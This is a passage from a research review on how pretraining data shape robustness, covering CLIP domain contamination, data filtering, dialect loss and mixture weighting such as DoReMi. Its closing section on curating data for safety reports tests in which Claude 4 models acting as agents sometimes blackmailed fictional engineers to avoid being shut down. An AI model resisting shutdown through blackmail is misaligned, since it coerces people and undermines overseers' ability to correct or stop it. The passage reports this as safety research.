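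The two studies address different questions. Fang and colleagues tested mainly models that learned the task during pretraining, so everything those models knew depended on the choice of pretraining images. In the experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues, pretraining supplied only a starting point, and the models learned the task from camera-trap photographs. A network may need a certain amount of training on photographs to get a good starting point, whatever those photographs show.

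The range of pretraining set sizes also differs. Most of the gains on iWildCam came between 5,000 and about a million images. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet, so adding more images had apparently stopped helping by then. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million image–caption pairs and tested them zero-shot on ImageNetV2 and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. More data did not noticeably change effective robustness, which agrees with the findings of Fang and colleagues.

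The main results may also be specific to iWildCam. On FMoW, the satellite task, pretrained models fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, as they did for most pairs of domains in DomainNet. The clearest exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where merging the pretraining labels into 232 classes removed the whole benefit.

### Learning to generalise or seeing the test in advance

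A varied training set could improve robustness by teaching a model features that carry over to kinds of image it has never seen, or simply by including the kinds of image in the test. ImageNet-Sketch was a new domain for models trained on ImageNet, which contains few drawings. It may not have been new to CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, where drawings are common.

An earlier study removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. But the cleaned dataset contained many other drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain the test domain even if they contain none of the test images. The paper estimates that at least 6.4 per cent of the cleaned dataset consisted of renditions, its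 term for sketches, paintings, clip art and other images with flat or simplified textures.

To measure the effect, they labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a large public set of captioned web images, and 12,000 images from the usual test sets. They used these labels to develop classifiers that separate natural images from renditions, and set the thresholds so that about 98 per cent of the images selected for each domain belonged there. The classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from about 200 million LAION images. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

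The table shows the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition test sets, models trained without renditions were about 40% as accurate as models trained on a random sample. This ratio held as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding natural images did not make up for the missing renditions.

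Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale data create only the "illusion" of generalisation to new domains. That is a little strong, since 17.8 per cent is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Renditions also don't explain the original puzzle, because the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as other LAION models on ImageNetV2 and two other sets of natural photographs. Training on varied photographs seems to be enough for robustness to shifts between kinds of photograph, but most of CLIP's success on drawings came from having drawings in its training data.

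Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural test images by less than a point and raised it on renditions by 23 points. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for the best balance as well, but their paper is inconsistent. They recommend between one and three natural images per rendition in the text but give the reverse ratio in a figure caption.

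### How much other domains help

Kempf and colleagues tested whether a model can learn about one style from another, which removing every kind of rendition at once does not show. They started with natural photographs and added clip art, infographics, paintings, rough line drawings and sketches from DomainNet one style at a time, keeping the total amount of data similar. The table gives accuracy on sketches of a fixed set of test classes.

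| Other styles in training | Sketches in training | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19.5 |
| None | Other possible answers | 19.2 |
| None | Classes outside the test | 27.1 |
| Four | None | 30.1 |
| Four | Other possible answers | 28.1 |
| Four | Classes outside the test | 36.9 |
| Four | All classes, including those tested | 44.3 |

The other four styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, although the added data contained no labelled sketches. This gain is 43 per cent of the gap between training on photographs and training on sketches of the test classes. Broad data therefore teaches a model to generalise to some extent, and familiarity accounts for the rest.

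The rows in which the model saw some sketches are odder. If the possible answers include cats and dogs, and the model has seen sketches of cats but not of dogs, it can learn that anything sketched is probably a cat, which makes it worse at recognising sketched dogs. Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation by using sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points. Partial coverage of a new domain can create a spurious correlation between style and label.

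Training on varied styles did not help with the rough line drawings. A model trained on all the styles recognised 50.7 per cent of these drawings for classes it had seen drawn this way, but only 1.7 per cent for other classes. The captions did not seem to be the cause, since removing style names from them made no improvement. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed these drawings with more separate internal features than it used for other styles, so what it had learned from photographs of dogs, for example, was of little use for recognising drawings of them.

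### Distortions that the web does not contain

There is also evidence that large models can handle unfamiliar images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that ImageNet-C, a standard test with noise, blur and compression artefacts, no longer tests anything new, because LAION contains plenty of noisy and blurred pictures. They designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, one that breaks it into bent vertical lines, and one that covers it with geometric shapes.

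Models did much worse on these distorted images than on ImageNet-C, and the differences between models were larger. But when 19 people classified the images under laboratory conditions, the best models matched or beat the best participants. In earlier tests of this kind, people had beaten the models.

The low scores alone don't show that the distortions are unfamiliar, because the distortions also destroy information, and Li and colleagues chose the strongest settings so that either people or a standard model would have to guess. Their other evidence is that LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images (about 70 compared with 40). If the distortions are rare on the web, familiarity with them can't explain the best models' performance. The objects themselves were familiar, though, because the test covers only 16 broad classes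 of ordinary objects.

### Well-aligned and poorly aligned images

Many recent domain generalisation methods start from CLIP and fine-tune it on the training domains. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines how much of their success comes from CLIP. For each test image, the researchers measured how close CLIP's vector for the image was to its vector for the correct label before any fine-tuning:

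$$\text{alignment}(I, T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T) \rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

Here $I$ is the image, $T$ is a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the similarity between the test image and its closest match in the pretraining data did. So a similar image in the pretraining data is not enough, and the model must also have learned what the image shows.

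The researchers split five DomainBed datasets at an alignment of 0.21 and called the two parts in-pretraining and out-of-pretraining. They discarded images with an alignment below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | In-pretraining (well aligned) | Out-of-pretraining (poorly aligned) |
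|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Training on the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood was the best single method on both parts, though a combination of two older methods narrowly beat it on the poorly aligned images. CLIPood and MIRO both keep the fine-tuned network close to the original CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning, especially on well-aligned images, so the model had lost some of what it learned in pretraining. CORAL, which makes features look alike across domains, did no better than ERM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing a pretrained model to ignore the domain can make it forget useful features. Its method instead teaches CLIP to recognise domains, then separates that knowledge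 from the classification.

On poorly aligned images, the best method still averaged 18.6 points below training on the target domain. The paper concludes that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. But the average depends heavily on one dataset, Terra Incognita, which consists of camera-trap images. On its poorly aligned images, the combined method scored 24.9 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for training on the target domain. On the other four datasets, CLIPood averages 66.4 per cent and target training 74.0, a gap of 7.6 points. On the well-aligned images of those four datasets, the gap is only 0.4 points (90.0 compared with 90.4 per cent).

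The pattern still holds, but the split does not cleanly separate unfamiliar images from difficult ones. Poorly aligned images often show the labelled object as a small part of a larger scene, and even models trained on the target domain do worse on them. The alignment score also uses the correct label, so a low score partly means that CLIP was already likely to be wrong.

### Extrapolation and dataset bias

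Pretraining also fails to help with some shifts that involve no unfamiliar inputs. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish two reasons a fine-tuned model can fail. It may have to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs, or it may rely on a spurious correlation because the fine-tuning data is biased. They argue that pretraining helps with the first problem but not the second. Their distinction is close to the one Ye and colleagues draw between diversity shift and correlation shift.

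Their argument starts with logistic regression. Suppose all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace $W$ of the space of possible inputs, and training starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$. If the logistic loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_W + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}},$$

where $w^*_W$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second term is the part of the starting weights at right angles to $W$. Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. Since these inputs all lie in $W$, the part at right angles to it never changes.

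For example, suppose a model's three inputs measure an animal's shape, how green the background is, and how much snow there is. If no fine-tuning photograph contains snow, the snow input is always zero. Training then sets the weights on shape and greenness to the same values from any starting point, but leaves the weight on snow unchanged. A random starting weight could make snow count as evidence for a camel. Pretraining on varied images might have reduced that weight to zero. But if greenness predicts the label in the fine-tuning data, no starting point will stop the model from using it.

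The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. In two of them, the test images contained nothing new. One added a tint that matched the label in training but not in the test, and the other changed how common each class was. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either change. Pretraining helped substantially in the other two, one with a tint in the test images that was never seen in training and one with upside-down test images.

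A comparison of 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained from scratch found that some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. The benefit was larger on sketches that a classifier could easily distinguish from ImageNet images than on those that resembled them. On ImageNetV2, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on 2 billion image–caption pairs.

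CLIP had a much smaller drop on the same test, but it had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. The theorem suggests that this happens because, once a model has trained on ImageNet, that dataset determines how the model treats similar images. Developers can therefore lose part of the benefit of broad pretraining when they adapt the model to their task.

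Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined pretraining with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced groups. On FMoW, each method gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and the combination gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, which suggests that they address different problems.

One experiment tested hair-colour classification on CelebA, where very few of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness. A second dataset had only 64 images: 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so that hair colour was almost the only difference between the two classes. Fine-tuning CLIP on these images gave high accuracy, and its worst-group accuracy was also high for its level of average accuracy, even though none of the images showed a man.

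Models trained from scratch on such edited images were also robust, but they needed many more of them to become comparably accurate. The pretrained model learned the right rule from the curated images, and its pretraining let it extend that rule from women to men. Editing also worked better than balancing the number of images in each group. However, this is only one task, and an unusually convenient one, because hair colour is easy to change in a photograph without altering anything else. Changing whether a tissue slide contains a tumour would be much harder.

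Pretraining generally doesn't address bias, but it can help if the fine-tuning data contain a few counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier study of language tasks in which pretrained models handled spurious correlations better because they generalised better from the few examples where the correlations didn't hold. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as a form of extrapolation. So a pretrained model may need fewer photographs of cows on sand, but it probably still needs some.

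### Language models

The finding that data matter more than the training method has a parallel in language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They looked at how the loss on one set of texts or questions, $L_y$, depends on the loss on another, $L_x$. For models trained in the same way, the two follow a curve:

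$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses such models can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted to the data. This relationship is a counterpart to accuracy on the line. A change in training that moves models to a different curve changes their loss on the second set for a given loss on the first.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot, while changing the tokenizer generally had a minor effect. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, had little effect, and changing the model size or optimiser settings had almost none. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on other tasks.

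The study compared only a few pretraining datasets, and most of the models trained for it had around 400 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. It also does not establish whether a dataset puts models on a better curve because it teaches more general skills or because it contains more text that resembles the test questions.

More varied pretraining text does not always help. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models saw the same facts in different numbers of contexts. With more variety, models took longer to learn the facts in familiar contexts. Whether it improved recall in unfamiliar ones depended on how the contexts were structured.

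Pretraining also limits what later training can achieve. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that good coverage, which concerns how much probability a pretrained model gives to good responses, is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-$N$ to succeed. Best-of-$N$ generates $N$ responses and keeps the best. If each response is good with probability $p$, at least one of the $N$ is good with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. For 100 responses, this is 63 per cent when $p = 0.01$ but only 0.01 per cent when $p$ is one in a million. Selecting among responses therefore could not make up for poor coverage of a new kind of task, much as fine-tuning did little for images that CLIP had not learned to recognise.

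*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that the data determine how a model generalises. The study tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two language models with public training data. In one test, the prompt contains three arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. The pattern resembles a spurious correlation because it holds in the examples but fails on the final problem.

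The larger OLMo3 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 81 per cent on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. The training data were in random order, so all the checkpoints had learned from the same distribution. Similar swings appeared in other tests, such as telling surprising truths from plausible falsehoods. Larger models generalised more often but were just as unstable on harder tasks. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

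Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determine which prevails. They report that data selection can steer and stabilise the outcome. The competition is a conjecture, but the swings between general and shallow solutions have practical consequences. They took one checkpoint that did well on their tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and a later one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same additional maths training. The first then scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and the second scored 29.8 per cent. Further pretraining improved performance on tasks like those in the training data, but did not produce a checkpoint that generalised better.

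## Filtering and mixing pretraining data

Language model developers start with far more web text than they can use, so they build a training set mainly by discarding text. Filtering with a classifier reliably raises average benchmark scores, but it can remove some kinds of text almost completely. Changing the proportions of the sources has a less reliable effect. There is little evidence on how either step affects performance in domains that the training data lack.

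### The steps of curation

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, describe a typical pipeline for text. It has five main steps, each with its own effect on coverage:

1. **Collection.** They took every page from before 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This gave them 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Collection sets the outer limit of coverage, unless developers add other sources later.
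2. **Filtering by rules.** Simple rules remove spam and pages in unwanted languages. Some pipelines also drop any page that contains a word on a block list. A single rule can remove a whole kind of text.
3. **Deduplication.** This removes repeated and nearly repeated text. Little unique content disappears, and rare material makes up a larger share of what remains.
4. **Filtering by a classifier.** A small model scores each document, and developers keep only the top scorers, often the top 10 per cent. This step can narrow coverage the most.
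5. **Weighting of sources.** Developers decide how often the model sees web pages, books, code and so on. This changes proportions but cannot supply a kind of text that no source contains.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. The block list used to filter C4, a widely used web dataset, removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those the classifier found. The classifier is rough, though. When native speakers checked samples, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents, and many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names.

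### A controlled test with images

To compare training sets fairly, *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) fixes the training recipe and lets researchers change only the data. The pool contains 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, with unsafe content and near-copies of test images removed. Researchers choose a subset, train a CLIP model on it with the standard code, and test the model on 38 datasets. Every training run processes the same number of examples, counting repeats, so it makes more passes over a smaller subset.

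The best filter in their own experiments combined two criteria. The first kept the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest image-caption similarity, as measured by an existing CLIP model. The second sorted images with English captions into 100,000 clusters and kept the clusters closest to the training images of ImageNet. The table gives zero-shot results at the largest scale.

| Filter | Pairs kept (billions) | ImageNet (%) | Six ImageNet shifts (%) | All 38 datasets (%) |
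|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 72.3 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rules | 1.3 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| CLIP similarity | 3.8 | 76.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| CLIP similarity and closeness to ImageNet | 1.4 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 66.3 |

The best filter improved accuracy under shift by 6.7 points, almost as much as on ImageNet, but it does not seem to have added any effective robustness. The filtered model scored 79.2 per cent on ImageNet and 67.9 per cent under shift. A line through the unfiltered models at the two largest scales, drawn on the transformed axes used for accuracy on the line, predicts 68.2 per cent under shift at that ImageNet accuracy. A line through two points is a crude baseline, but the result is consistent with the earlier finding that models trained on different amounts of the same kind of data lie on one line.

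The filter also selects images that resemble ImageNet, and the shifted test sets contain mostly the same kinds of object as ImageNet. Its gain across all 38 datasets was smaller, at 4.2 points. Some narrow filters reduced performance on other tasks. At the second-largest scale, keeping only English captions that contained the name of an ImageNet class raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9 to 56.1 per cent but lowered the score for matching images with captions from 41.9 to 35.2.

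Gadre and colleagues also examined geographic diversity. Their models did better than ImageNet-trained ones but worse than models fine-tuned on curated, diverse datasets. Restricting the captions to English may partly explain the weaker performance, although they did not test this.

### A controlled test with text

DataComp-LM applies the same design to language models. Li and colleagues fix the architecture and training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and test each model on 53 tasks. Their main measure, CORE, averages accuracy on 22 of these tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Dataset rankings at small scales closely matched those at a larger scale, so developers can test a filter on small models before using it for a large one.

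The table compares filters for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Filter | CORE |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Classifier on document embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the text is useful | 28.6 |
| Text that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The winner, fastText, is a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. For positive examples, Li and colleagues used instructions with answers from a dataset called OpenHermes and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were random web pages. The choice of positive examples made a large difference. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, these gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10 per cent of documents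 worked better than keeping 15 or 20 per cent.

Leaked test questions do not explain the gains, since scores on two major benchmarks rose slightly when Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could find. But the filter's positive examples are mostly questions and answers, as are many of the tests, so the filter may partly select text that resembles the tests in style. The main results also do not separate familiar tasks from shifted ones, so they include no equivalent of the ImageNet shifts. The filtered data left models weaker at code and maths, and Li and colleagues added specialised datasets for both before training their final model.

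However, adding sources does not always raise the average score. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised CORE by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text had passed the fastText filter.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) called it an open question whether quality filters were worthwhile. Later results support filtering, at least for benchmark scores. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested billion-parameter models trained on English and 20 other languages, and found that keeping the top 10 per cent of documents by classifier score clearly beat rule-based filtering. This was true even when the classifier was trained only on English, and training it on all the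 languages improved results only slightly.

### What a quality filter leaves out

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why a filter does not simply select text that resembles its positive examples. Let $h$ be the probability of a document in the high-quality set and $b$ its probability in the web data. An ideal classifier gives it the score

$$\frac{h}{h + b},$$

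which ranks documents by the ratio $h/b$. Suppose encyclopaedia articles make up 30 per cent of the high-quality set and 10 per cent of the web, while step-by-step explanations make up 5 and 0.1 per cent. The ratios are 3 and 50. The explanations rank far higher, although the high-quality set contains six times as much encyclopaedia text. A strict threshold would remove the encyclopaedia articles altogether, and no later reweighting could bring them back.

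Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. As they tightened the filter, accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But for most choices of the high-quality set, loss on that set fell at first and then rose. For two of those choices, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the high-quality text worse than a model trained on unfiltered data did.

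The average combined two opposite trends, which appeared when the researchers divided the documents in one high-quality set into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering tightened, loss fell steadily on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The researchers consider this beneficial because the low-scoring documents resemble noisy web text and are less like the benchmark questions. But if a developer's users write like those documents, the same filtering reduces the model's coverage of their text.

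The scores also seem to measure something narrower than quality. If they measured how clean a text is, training on higher-scoring text should sometimes improve predictions even on lower-scoring text, because clean text is easier to learn from. Nait Saada and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed clean and deliberately damaged documents, but not when they compared groups of documents with different classifier scores. They conclude that the scores have more to do with style and subject. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) raises a related concern that malicious actors could get material past the filter by exploiting weaknesses in classifiers that imitate a language model's ratings of educational value.

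Filtering can greatly reduce a dialect's share of the data. Deas and colleagues classified 0.03 per cent of documents in FineWeb, a large web dataset, as African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value, the share was 0.0009 per cent, about a thirtieth of that. They also tested 16 filters, and most were less likely to keep African American Language than mainstream English associated with white Americans. The difference was particularly clear for social media posts and song lyrics.

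A filter can also select by social background within standard written English. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text, and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas.

None of these studies of dialect and background measures how much worse the resulting language models work for people whose writing the filter removes. But the earlier results on images show the risk, since models trained without drawings did poorly on drawings no matter how many photographs they were trained on.

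### Worst-case weights for sources

After filtering the data, developers still have to choose how much of each source to use. Adding text from one source can make a model worse on another. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that a small model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. When nine tenths of the training text was news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, because the model mainly fitted the more common text.

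Oren and colleagues tried to prevent this with CVaR, which trains on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. It failed badly when applied to single sentences, with perplexity above 80, because the worst sentences were often garbled. They therefore grouped sentences into ten topics with a standard clustering method and let the adversary change only the topic proportions. No topic's share could grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, a topic with 10 per cent of the text could rise to at most 50 per cent.

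Oren and colleagues also had to change the loss. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews even for an ideal model, so an adversary that picks topics by loss alone keeps choosing news. They subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, taken from a simple model of word pairs. With both changes, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use the same idea to choose data for a much larger model. Their algorithm has three stages:

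1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of the sources.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, treating each source as a group. The adversary raises the weight of sources where the proxy's loss is furthest above the reference model's.
3. Average the source weights over all the steps of the second stage, then train the large model in the ordinary way on data mixed in those proportions.

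If $L_i(\theta)$ is the proxy's average loss per token on source $i$ and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, the second stage solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_i w_i \left[L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}}\right],$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The difference in brackets is the excess loss. In practice, Xie and colleagues set negative differences for single tokens to zero before averaging. The result takes the place of the group's loss in the group DRO update, with a step size of 1. After each update, they also share a thousandth of the total weight equally among the sources, which keeps every weight above zero.

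The table shows one update for three sources that start with equal weights. For simplicity, it assumes the proxy's loss is at least as high as the reference model's on every token. The last column gives the weights if the adversary used only the proxy's loss.

| Source | Proxy loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | New weight | New weight from loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
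| Code | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Chat logs | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Chat logs have the highest loss, but the reference model does barely better on them, so more training on them would probably achieve little. Using the excess loss shifts training towards web pages, where the reference model's lower loss is evidence that improvement is possible. The reference model's losses play the same role as the baselines $r_e$ in the general form of minimax training.

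Xie and colleagues tested this choice with 280-million-parameter models, measuring log-perplexity (the average loss) on the worst source. It was 2.39 with the default weights, 2.19 with DoReMi, and 2.66 when the adversary used only the proxy's loss. Targeting the highest loss therefore led to a higher worst-case loss than keeping the default weights.

DoReMi's main experiment used the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources. It chose the mixture using a proxy model with 280 million parameters, which raised the share of general web text from 11 to 61 per cent and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this mixture averaged 26.6 per cent accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the default mixture. It reached the default model's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Choosing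 the weights took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large model.

That gain depends heavily on the proxy's size. With proxies of 70 million, 150 million and 1 billion parameters, the large model averaged 21.1, 22.5 and 22.4 per cent, so the improvement was 1 to 2.5 points instead of 6.5. The largest proxy also produced a very different mixture, with only 12 per cent general web text and 33 per cent from a collection of pages linked on Reddit. Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimiser works less well for larger models. The largest proxy was a worse language model than one of the same size trained on the default mixture, although the mixture it produced still helped the large model. Theory is little help here because most guarantees for DRO cover only convex problems, as Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*.

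### Simple baselines, regression and dynamic mixing

An independent comparison in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller advantage for minimax weights. It used models with a billion parameters, trained on 17 sources from the Pile and tested on 13 benchmarks.

| How the mixture was chosen | Average score (%) |
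|---|---|
| By hand | 45.75 |
| General web text only | 47.83 |
| DoReMi | 47.94 |
| RegMix | 48.22 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 48.50 |

DoReMi beat human-chosen weights by 2.2 points, but it beat training on web text alone by only 0.1. Similarly, Li and colleagues got better results from their filtered web text without the additional sources. General web text is hard to beat on broad benchmarks, perhaps because it already covers many subjects.

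RegMix belongs to a second family of methods, which predict the effect of a mixture from small experiments. Developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a regression from the source weights to the loss on a validation set, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. Unlike DoReMi, RegMix requires a validation set that represents the intended use. It also assumes that the best mixture for small models trained on little data remains the best at full scale.

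That assumption can fail. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of importance of some sources changed when the amount of data grew tenfold. In a second test, built around two unusual sources, GitHub code and emails from the company Enron, RegMix averaged 33.2 per cent, compared with 37.7 for the hand-chosen weights and 38.2 for DoReMi. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which estimates a probability distribution over mixtures, scored 38.4 and needed about a tenth of DoReMi's computation. DoReMi needs so much data to settle on a mixture partly because its weights fluctuate strongly during training.

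Dynamic methods change the mixture as training goes on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, estimate how a small increase in the weight of source $S$ would change the loss $f$ on a validation task:

$$I_f(S) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(z, \theta).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the source's gradients point in much the same direction as the task's, the result is negative, meaning more text from this source should lower the task's loss. Between stages of training, the method reweights the sources to balance the total predicted benefit, an even spread of that benefit over tasks and a varied mixture.

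In the experiments, the most useful sources changed during training and differed between model sizes, which a fixed mixture cannot reflect. For a model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the best version of the method improved results on nine benchmarks by an average of 2 per cent. A simpler version beat RegMix with a fifth of the computation. Like RegMix, the method improves performance on the tasks the developer chose for validation.

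### Domains outside the mixture

Most of these results are averages over benchmarks or over sources that the training data already contain. Xie and colleagues present DoReMi as a way to handle the shift between pretraining and later tasks, but measured perplexity only on the 22 sources in the mixture. Group DRO's guarantee is also limited to those sources, since its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of them. Some of the five tasks, such as the trivia questions, draw on Wikipedia, which was also in the mixture.

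The arXiv result comes closer to testing a missing domain. The large model saw about 11 billion tokens of arXiv papers with the default weights and fewer than 400 million with DoReMi, yet its log-perplexity on arXiv improved from 1.64 to 1.38. Learning from other sources can apparently make up for a large cut in one. But the default model's log-perplexity is between 1.58 and 1.71 on every source, which is surprising for texts as different as novels and computer code, so these figures deserve some caution.

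Oren and colleagues tested the models trained on Yelp reviews and news on a domain absent from training, hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Worst-case training over topics lowered perplexity there by about 4 points, not much less than on Yelp. Hotel and restaurant reviews share features such as comments on service, so this shows robustness to a similar domain. A harder test would leave out a whole source, such as legal documents, both when choosing the weights and when training the model, and then measure perplexity on that source.

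## Curating pretraining data to shape safe behaviour

Developers use the filters and mixture weights described so far to make models more capable, but they can also curate pretraining data to make models behave safely. A language model usually learns to act as an assistant only in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Post-training can't cover every situation the model will meet. The hypothesis is that behaviour learned in pretraining holds in more situations than behaviour learned in post-training.

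It depends on four premises, and evidence could count against each of them:

- In situations that post-training did not cover, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. If the effect of curated documents faded in situations unlike those they describe, that would count against this premise.
- Training on descriptions of good conduct changes what a model does. A model that could recite its principles but acted on different ones would be a counterexample.
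- What a model learns early survives later training. This is wrong if a little conflicting training can reverse it.
- A model can't make up for material that developers removed. This is wrong if it can infer the material from the remaining data or use it when someone supplies it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports signs that models fall back on what they learned in pretraining. Nearly all the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. In tests where the models acted as agents, they sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated such prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories tend to do.

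### Removing hazardous knowledge

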